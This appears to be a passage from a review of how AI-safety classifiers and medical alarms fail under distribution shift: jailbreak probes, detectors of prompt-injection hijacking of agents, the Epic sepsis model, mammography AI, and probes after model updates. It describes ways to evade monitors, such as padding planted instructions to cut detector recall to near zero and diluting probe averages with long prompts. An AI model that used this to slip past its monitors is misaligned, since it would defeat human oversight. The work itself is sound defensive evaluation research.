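The linear probe averages its score over every token. If the attack takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, it contributes one nine-thousandth of the average, and the surrounding code contributes the rest. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but the weights still have to add up to one, so a very large number of slightly relevant tokens can together outweigh a few important ones.

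Other designs use the highest score that any token gets. This prevents surrounding code from diluting an attack, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of being flagged. As a compromise, the selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token is less likely to trigger it.

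Kramár and colleagues don't give AUROCs for these test sets, so it is unclear how well the failing probes still ranked long prompts. The attention probe flagged no ordinary long prompts, which suggests its threshold was too high for that length. A separate threshold for long prompts might have recovered some of the missed attacks. The linear probe looks worse. It caught 0.9% of long attacks and flagged 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, which is barely better than chance.

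Comparing the designs by AUROC without the shift in inputs would have favored the wrong one. Kramár and colleagues also compared them on public classification tasks, using a different model and no change of inputs between training and test. The attention probe had the highest median AUROC on those tasks, 0.983, while the rolling-window design had 0.979.

### What one pooled pass mark lets through

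If Google had required a weighted test error below 4%, the attention probe would have passed with 3.5%, despite missing 88% of long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper language model, would also have passed with 3.7%, despite missing 55% of long attacks. A variant that missed no long attacks but flagged 6.5% of ordinary long prompts would have failed with 4.5%.

A stricter cutoff of 3% would have excluded the attention probe, but the selected probe would still have passed, even though it missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories and 26% of the gradual conversations. Because attackers can choose the format, a developer should set a separate minimum recall for each format and a separate false-alarm limit for each kind of harmless traffic.

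It is also hard to tell how many misses on one kind of attack the pooled score tolerates. Applying the stated weights to the nine test results individually gives the attention probe an error of 7.3%, about twice the published figure. Presumably some of the test sets were grouped before weighting, which would make a failure on any one kind of attack count for less than it would under the stated formula.

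Kramár and colleagues changed the weights during the project. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that this led to extremely high miss rates, and raised the weight to 5. They published both sets of results. Under the first weighting, the attention probe tied for third among fifteen classifiers, although it missed 92% of long attacks. Under the second, it ranked ninth of sixteen. The change was sensible, but an acceptance criterion needs weights that are fixed before the test.

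Some of the test sets were fairly small. All but one of the published miss rates for long attacks are, after rounding, multiples of 1/231, so nearly all the classifiers were apparently tested on 231 such prompts. Even a probe that missed none of them could have a true miss rate of 1.3%. The error margins are wide enough that Kramár and colleagues decline to name one best design. The evidence is much stronger for the large failures, such as 88% and 99%, than for how the best few probes rank. Kramár and colleagues also say their methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

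### Rare attacks on agents

Instructions planted in an email or a web page can hijack an AI agent that reads it. Because a hijacked agent must act through its tools, several research groups have built detectors that examine the record of its tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a threshold-free measure, and six had no test on a second benchmark or a similar test. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some evaluations.

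Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests themselves, starting with AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic records from five areas, including banking and email. They built three simple detectors:

- The behaviour detector uses ten features that don't depend on which tools the agent called, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' replies.
- The combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
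- The sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten features.

Each threshold was the score that 80% of the attacks in the training data reached.

The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless records. About half of the test records were attacks, which gives a precision of 80%. If 2% of an organisation's sessions were hijacked, precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every correct one. The sequence detector had a higher AUROC, 0.936, and a precision of 24%, but it caught only 68% of attacks instead of the 80% intended when its threshold was set.

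Precision also depended on which harmless records were in the test. The combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless records but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless records that are difficult to tell from attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless test records. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if the test had no hard negatives and 3.9% if all its harmless records were hard negatives. Two tests with the same attack rate could therefore give threefold different precisions for the same detector.

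### Unfamiliar tools

Companies keep giving their agents new tools. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a random share of the tools at test time and changed nothing else.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
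| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Sequence, trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The first three detectors ended up in reverse order. The change was gradual, and by the time about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools, the combined detector had already lost its advantage over the behaviour detector. A developer who chose the detector with the highest AUROC on familiar tools would have chosen the one that deteriorated most.

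The sequence detector has an input that means "unknown tool", but no training record contained it, so the network never learned how to handle it. That input raised the scores of harmless records, which explains the false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the detector with 20% of the tool names randomly replaced by the unknown marker. This did not reduce performance on familiar tools, and it kept the false-positive rate almost flat. It only partly protected the ranking, since the retrained detector still ended below the behaviour detector when every tool was unknown.

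Thresholds also failed in a detector that had no such untrained input. It uses an existing language model to convert the text of each step, including the tool's name, into numbers, so it handles a new name like any other text. When Abbasi and colleagues kept each of the five areas out of training in turn, AUROC fell from 0.998 on familiar areas to between 0.904 and 0.959 on the excluded one, which is still good. But the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of the areas, and recall fell to 35% in banking and 62% in email. A fixed safety margin wouldn't have solved the problem, because the same method of setting the threshold made it too loose in some areas and too strict in others.

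Resetting the threshold without labels helped only a little. The method used 200 unlabelled records from the new area to choose a threshold that restored the old alert rate. The combined detector's false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. When the same method was applied to the sequence detector, with attacks making up 2% of records, recall dropped to 12–27%. The alert rate returned to its old level, but the detector now ranked records so poorly that most alerts went to the wrong ones.

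Attackers could also change the inputs deliberately. The detectors had largely learned to associate shorter tool replies with hijacking, and the attacker writes one of those replies. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the combined detector's recall from 77% to 3% and the sequence detector's from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the padded instructions would still have hijacked the agent, so the result is evidence of a weakness in the detectors but doesn't show that the attack would work.

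### From one benchmark to another

The hardest test applied detectors trained on AgentDrift to recorded AgentDojo runs of five commercial models. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. At its old threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because the scores were almost unrelated to whether the agent had been hijacked.

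The AgentDojo records contained enough information to find the attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo, the AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.996. The highest came from a detector that uses the words in the full text of each record. When trained on AgentDrift, the same kind of detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but only 0.52 on AgentDojo.

Its near-perfect scores reflected how researchers made the two benchmarks. In AgentDrift, the string "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training records and 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five stock attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A detector can score well by learning either pattern, without recognizing hijacking. This is a good reason to distrust an AUROC of 0.99 on a single benchmark, and to first check how a simple word-counting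 detector scores on it.

One existing monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. It receives the user's request and the agent's actions but not the planted text, and it wasn't trained on either benchmark. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo.

AlignmentCheck flags a run if it objects to any step. It caught 90% of hijacked runs and flagged 17% of harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 9.6%, so most of its alerts would be false. When it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead, its AUROC hardly changed (0.934), but it flagged only 3.8% of harmless runs, and its precision more than tripled to 32%. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the same version flagged 31% of harmless records and had a precision of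 5.4%.

These results come from one pair of benchmarks, tested in one direction, and AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless runs. The benchmarks differed in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful attack, so the study can't identify which difference caused the failure. Abbasi and colleagues also looked for the reversal of rankings within AgentDojo by leaving out one group of tasks at a time, but it didn't appear consistently. Before releasing AlignmentCheck, Meta had evaluated it on AgentDojo, which may have inflated its results there.

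### Holding out whole datasets

Two benchmarks give only one example of transfer, but Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 public datasets. They contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and Fomin trained linear probes to detect the malicious ones. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random, so the training and test sets both contain prompts from every dataset. Fomin compared this with holding out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out.

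For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. The share of harmful-benign pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUROC gap between the two methods ranged from 0.080 to 0.165, though every model had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation.

Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe can classify a prompt correctly by recognising its source. A separate classifier identified the source from the same internal states with 89% accuracy. But this isn't the whole explanation, because some mixed datasets also had large gaps in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar sources. On one that was half malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it hadn't. On another mixed dataset, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. A developer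 couldn't have predicted from the cross-validation results which kind of dataset to expect in use.

The threshold didn't transfer well either. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in one unseen dataset of instructions and 17.4% of the emails in another, taken from the Enron archive. They caught 99% of attacks in InjecAgent, where malicious instructions arrive through a tool, but only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered the overall false-positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7%, but also cut detection of instructions hidden in emails and other documents from 67% to 53%. According to Fomin, the best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets, so no single better threshold was available.

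Part of the fall in AUROC may be a threshold problem. The 0.912 figure pools scores from many separately trained probes, one for each dataset left out. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, a benign prompt scored by the first can outrank a malicious prompt scored by the second, even if each probe ranks its own prompts correctly. AUROC can't be calculated separately for a dataset with only one class. The pooled figure is still relevant to someone who wants one threshold for every kind of traffic, but it overstates how much the ranking within any one kind has deteriorated.

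Fomin tried seven remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the parts of the internal states that best identified the source. Their effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7 points. Removing the source information made performance worse overall, probably because some of it overlaps with the information about harm.

Fomin also tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, which needs no training on these datasets, using four wordings of the question. Depending on the wording, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, with false-positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%. With the wording that caught 93%, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

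Holding out a public dataset only approximates a change in real traffic, which could be milder or more severe. Fomin's tests also don't include attackers who respond to the probe. But they show that random splitting can make a probe look far better than it is on any source it hasn't seen. Leaving out whole datasets takes little time when the classifier is a linear probe that trains in minutes.

### A fixed threshold on unfamiliar images

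In a similar case from computer vision, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, 2026) built a gate that rejects images in which an object detector has probably missed a person. They set its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on ordinary photographs, then applied the same threshold to six other kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and bad-weather photographs.

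In the photographs that the gate accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% without a gate. In the accepted images of the other six kinds, it found 34.2% on average, ranging from 71% in bad weather to 12% for tattoos. The gate's lead over a simpler method, which measures how far an image is from the training images, shrank from 19 points to 1.4. These figures reflect failures of both the gate and the object detector, which finds fewer people in a sketch than in a photograph. Even so, a gate that worked as intended would have rejected most of the images in which the detector missed someone.

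### Failures of ranking and failures of the threshold

Ranking failures and threshold failures need different repairs. Only the move from AgentDrift to AgentDojo was clearly a failure of ranking, and the remedy was new training data or a different kind of detector. The clearest threshold failure was in the agent detector that converts each step's text into numbers. It still ranked records well in new areas, so labelled examples from each area would have been enough to reset its threshold. Unfamiliar tools damaged both the ranking and the threshold of the combined and sequence detectors, and Fomin's pooled figures mix the two kinds of failure. For Gemini's long prompts and the image gate, the published error rates aren't enough to tell which kind of failure occurred. This is a practical reason to report AUROC on each shifted test set even when the decision depends on a threshold.

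The rolling-window probe and the sequence detector trained with hidden tool names held up because their developers knew which change was coming and prepared for it. Their results don't show robustness to other changes, and the rolling-window probe did badly on attacks rewritten as stories. AlignmentCheck kept its ranking across both benchmarks with no training on either, but it too needed a threshold set on local data. When Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold for its Llama version on AgentDojo runs instead of AgentDrift records, its recall on AgentDojo fell by 7.5 percentage points and its false-positive rate by 6.4 points.

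## Did classifiers accepted in medicine hold up in hospitals?

The failures described so far came from tests researchers set up. Hospitals have used alarms on real patients for years, and their records usually show afterwards who was ill. The best-documented cases are software for predicting sepsis and for reading mammograms.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm when Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as its first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them.

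Epic's internal documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The hospital sent alerts at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At that threshold, the model flagged 18% of all patients and caught 33% of sepsis cases, with a false-positive rate of 17%. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

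Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged 843 patients who had sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of those patients got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who didn't. The model therefore caught roughly 21% of the sepsis patients whose treatment was late, and it flagged 38 patients in total for each one it caught.

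### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the threshold. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. It also said that each health system has to set its own threshold, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

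A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it can't improve AUROC. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.63 implies a recall of 31% at a false-positive rate of 17%, close to the 33% observed. Halving the false-positive rate would cut recall to about 18% and raise precision only from 12% to 13%. With the AUROC that Epic had reported, the model would have caught 52% to 65% of cases at the 17% false-positive rate. So most of the shortfall came from poor ranking, which tuning the threshold would not have fixed. Other researchers quoted by EHRIntelligence tried higher thresholds on Epic's model and found that they led to too many missed cases and later detection.

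Epic was right that one threshold doesn't suit every hospital. In two county emergency departments in 2023, a threshold of 6 flagged 4.9% of 145,885 visits, about a quarter of the share at Michigan. A lower share is expected because many emergency department patients go home the same day. But the model's sensitivity for sepsis within a six-hour window was also low there, at 14.7%.

An alarm may still be useful even if its model ranks patients poorly. MetroHealth in Cleveland randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care with or without the model's warning shown to staff. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an Epic nursing director said that patients with sepsis in the warning group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer. This is the developer's account, and the trial ended early, which tends to exaggerate benefits. MetroHealth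 had also built a team of doctors and pharmacists around the alert, so the trial measured the alert's effect with that team's help.

### When does sepsis begin?

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic developed the model on cases billed as sepsis and counted onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, objects that billing practices vary and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He also says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined onset differently.

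Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters. They assigned each of 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan the highest score the model had produced up to a cutoff time, and varied only that cutoff.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Recall at a score of 6 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
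| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model can therefore look very good or no better than guessing. The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage, because a model that uses clinicians' orders as inputs can score well by repeating what the clinicians already suspect.

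Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data and fewer chances to produce a high score. Still, an alarm is supposed to warn staff before they act, so the last row is closest to the result a hospital needs. Epic replied that several organisations had studied the same model in other clinical workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

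Even the formal criteria may put the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset time set by Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most. A model could predict that time perfectly and still alert staff hours after many clinicians would have begun treatment.

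### Did the revised model hold up?

Epic's second version is the better example of performance that lasted. Epic had measured an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In 2026, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four other health systems, which is consistent with Epic's results. When they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests, AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, whereas the first version had failed badly on a similar check.

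Both studies include Michigan, so the two versions of the model can be roughly compared there. At a false-positive rate of 17%, the first version caught 33% of sepsis cases and the revised version caught 60%. Precision rose only from 12% to 13% because sepsis was rarer among the patients in the newer test. That test also included emergency visits, many of which were easy to rule out, so these figures probably overstate how much the model's ranking improved.

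There are two other reasons for caution. All four health systems had first tuned the model on their own records, so nobody knows how well it would have worked without tuning. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, where recall falls from 60% to 42% if those cases count as misses.

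Staff who responded to every score above the threshold would still deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would be false.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, trained the revised model on its own patients and ran it silently for over five months in 2024 before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the AUROC over 198,494 visits was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under criteria based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. If the hospital required an AUROC of at least 0.9, the same scores would pass under the Medicare-based criteria and fail under the other two definitions. The researchers detected no drift, but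 five months is a short time to look for it.

The overall AUROC also overstated performance on the sicker patients. About two-thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, and very few of them had sepsis. These easy cases raised the overall AUROC under Sepsis-3 to 0.89. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 0.75.

Patient mix may also explain part of the difference between hospitals in the 2026 study. The median stay was about five hours at MetroHealth and Emory, the two systems with the highest AUROCs, and about a day or longer at Michigan and Oregon, where AUROC was lower. The first version's performance also varied with patient mix. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, in which that version did worse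 where sepsis was more common.

The improvement has not reached every hospital. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Mia, a commercial AI system, reads mammograms and gives each woman a score from 0 to 1 for the chance of cancer. Researchers in Aberdeen ran it on 55,916 screens taken in the Grampian region of Scotland between 2016 and 2019. Its AUROC was 0.95. At the threshold its maker had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

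Mia had been tested on other mammography machines but not on the model that Grampian used, so its maker calculated a new threshold from a sample of local screens with known outcomes. When the researchers applied this threshold month by month, they found that the share of women Mia flagged had jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, from between 8% and 13% a month to between 24% and 39%. Mia had not changed, but each of the four machines had received a software upgrade at the time of its jump. The first radiologist to read the images recalled about the same share of women before and after.

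The threshold clearly failed, but whether the ranking also got worse is unknown. The researchers report one AUROC for the whole period and none for the upgraded machines alone. Only 66 of the 450 cancers and 18% of the cancer-free screens came after an upgrade. Fewer than 3% of the pairs of cancer and cancer-free screens used to calculate the AUROC therefore come entirely from upgraded machines, so even much worse ranking among them would barely have lowered the 0.95. The radiologist's steady results suggest that the images still contained the necessary information, but not that Mia could use it as well as before.

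The maker then set one threshold for the old software and another for the new. The table compares the results on 45,444 screens that the maker had not used to set the thresholds.

| | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Women flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 298 | 48.3% | 1.4% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 277 | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| First radiologist | 261 | 5.4% | 10.7% |

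With the new thresholds, Mia missed 21 more cancers but flagged about 16,000 fewer women, or roughly 760 fewer for each additional missed cancer. It still flagged more than the 9% that British screening standards allow, although that limit applies to the final decision after two readers. It also flagged 47 of 138 cancers that screening had missed and doctors found later.

The repair required labelled data. The maker first used 200 confirmed cancers, then asked for 35 more because so few of the 200 came from upgraded machines. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, finding 35 takes more than 4,000 screens, and a hospital would be using the wrong threshold while it waited. It could change the threshold sooner by choosing one that flagged the same share of women as before, but it would not know how many cancers the new threshold missed.

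### Later mammography tests

Blum, Morant and colleagues found the same problem with a different product in Switzerland. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), they ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. They first chose a single threshold for all the machines by maximising Youden's J, then a separate one for each machine.

| Machine | Flagged, single threshold | Recall | Flagged, own threshold | Recall |
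|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Images from the Philips machine got much lower scores, so the single threshold missed a third of the cancers in them. Blum and colleagues consider performance on that machine poor even after the adjustment, and suggest that some machines may have to be used without AI. The evidence that the classifier ranked Philips images poorly is weaker than their conclusion implies. With a separate threshold for each machine, J was 0.69 for Philips, 0.75 for Siemens and 0.74 for GE, and the Philips images included only 35 cancers. A lower threshold might have caught more of those cancers with an acceptable number of false alarms, since the Philips images still had the fewest flags. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same images,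 which inflates the results for all three machines.

Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, it found 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared up to 39 months later, while the first human reader found 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. The researchers then ran it on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect their care, and found a distribution shift that required a new threshold, even though the past mammograms came from the same health service.

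### When harm is rarely confirmed

A biopsy or a later screen eventually settled most of the Scottish cases. The operator of a language-model filter rarely gets such confirmation, because people who obtain help with an attack don't report it. The operator can always see the share of traffic flagged, however. In Grampian, the share flagged roughly tripled within a short time, which would have been enough to reveal the upgrade. At Michigan, it would not have revealed the poor ranking, because an alarm that flagged 18% of patients could have been flagging the right or wrong ones. Threshold failures like Grampian's should therefore be detectable in language-model filters too, but a poor ranking can go unnoticed until somebody labels a sample.

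An alarm can also distort the labels used to check it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their 2026 results, although sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the new model was introduced. Similarly, when a filter blocks a request, nobody learns whether the answer would have caused harm. Running a classifier silently, as Mass General Brigham did, avoids both problems during the test.

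Developers of monitors for AI agents should also watch for label leakage. A monitor tested on complete records may score well because it can see the agent's refusal, or the damage already done, at the end. The fix that Kamran and colleagues applied to sepsis prediction works here too. Each record should end at the moment when the monitor would have to act.

Hospital results are a weaker guide to how well a filter will catch attacks. Tumours don't change in response to new software, and a scanner upgrade shifts the scores once, so a corrected threshold can last until the next upgrade. Attackers keep adapting after the developer has adjusted the threshold, so recall measured on last year's confirmed cases is likely to overstate a filter's future recall, even if the same method works well for a mammogram reader. False-alarm rates should carry over better, because most ordinary users aren't trying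 to change their scores.

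## Can a threshold be kept valid after the underlying model changes?

A developer can change every score at once by updating the language model behind the filter. This is a particular problem for activation probes, which read the model's internal states. The update changes the classifier's inputs while the classifier stays the same, as happened in Grampian when a software upgrade made Mia flag about three times as many women.

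### Why the scores move

A language model represents each word fragment of a prompt as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. A linear probe takes the numbers from one layer, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + … + b

The developer chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to separate harmful from benign prompts on the old model. Further training changes the numbers *h*, even for prompts that aren't in the new training data, while *w*, *b* and the threshold stay the same.

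The direction of a change in the model's states affects the probe's scores more than its size does. Even a small change can shift every score if it is in the direction that the probe's weights measure, while the scores stay the same after a large change that the weights don't pick up. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled when Llama 3 was updated to Llama 3.1, even though a standard measure of similarity between the two models' states never fell below 0.993 out of 1 at any layer.

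In the running example, an update that added 1.3 to every score would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% and recall from 50% to 90%, but leave AUROC at 0.95. If the benign scores instead kept their mean but became 25% more spread out, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 3.1%.

Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes are enough to explain how the false-positive rates of real probes change. They shifted and rescaled the old benign scores to match the mean and spread measured after the update, then calculated how many would pass the threshold. In 22 tests where the false-positive rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, this calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 17, compared with 9 when they adjusted only the mean. The calculation needs scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change only after the fact.

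### Eighteen thresholds after an update

The main experiment covers 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates were also tested on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. Each comparison uses a probe trained on the old model with 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and a threshold set to flag at most 1% of benign calibration prompts. The same test prompts were then run through the old and new models without changing the probe or the threshold.

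The first phase mostly covers updates that turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of that phase's nine comparisons. The second phase mostly covers updates between versions or training stages of chat models. The rate at least doubled in two of its nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The table gives seven of the 18 comparisons.

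| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat-training stage | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
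| OLMo 2 7B, last training stage | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The worst case was the update from Mistral's base model to its chat model, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is an average of ratios over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs from 15.12 / 1.01.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in either direction in the 18 comparisons.

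Recall rose in all ten comparisons where the false-positive rate at least doubled, so those filters would have caught more attacks while refusing many more ordinary requests. Users would complain, and the developer would probably find out. The update between two Mistral chat models is more dangerous because recall halved while false alarms almost disappeared, leaving users little reason to complain. This is the only such case among the 18 comparisons, and the update also changed settings for how the model handles long inputs, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

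The effect on some prompts was larger than the averages suggest. Shire and Kim also tested the probe on 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. At one middle layer of the Mistral model, the share of these that the probe flagged rose from 5% to 48%.

The type of training also mattered. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral's base model once on general instructions and once on data meant to make it safer. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. Longer training didn't make the damage worse. They think safety training moves benign prompts towards the region that the probe classifies as harmful, but they did only one training run per dataset. If they are right, a developer who makes a model more cautious may unintentionally make its filter refuse more too.

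The count of 11 damaged thresholds out of 18 is less solid than the large individual changes. Shire and Kim chose the cut-off of a doubling or halving after seeing the first results, and in four of the 11 the range over random splits included a factor of 2. With thresholds set for 5% false positives instead of 1%, six of the 18 were damaged. The difference between the phases is also hard to interpret, because the first phase fed the models raw text and most of the second used their chat formats. When the second-phase probes read the end of the prompt instead of averaging over it, no false-positive rate doubled. Of the two rates that had doubled with averaging, one stayed near its pre-update level and the other fell by at least half. A third rate, which had hardly changed with averaging, also fell by at least half. The study therefore doesn't identify a kind of update after which a developer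 can safely skip rechecking the threshold.

### What AUROC can establish after an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, had instead asked whether an old probe still ranks prompts well on an updated model. Duan trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The two broad kinds of update were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights to change how the model behaves.

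Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure. Quantisation caused a big drop in 1.9% of 840 tests and no operational failures. LoRA fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43% of tests, or 54% when the model had also been quantised, and an operational failure in 14%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. They had a big drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the probes that separate unsafe requests from safe lookalikes.

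In most cases the updated model still contained the information the probe needed. Retraining a probe on it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan suggests that quantisation preserves the model's states because it is designed to keep behaviour the same, whereas fine-tuning can rearrange them.

None of Shire and Kim's 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria. The two results are compatible because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. For the same reason, Duan's good result for quantisation is less reassuring than it looks. Quantisation could raise every score and cause far too many refusals at the old threshold, yet leave AUROC unchanged. Duan didn't measure the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, and Shire and Kim didn't test quantised models, so neither study shows whether a threshold stays valid after quantisation.

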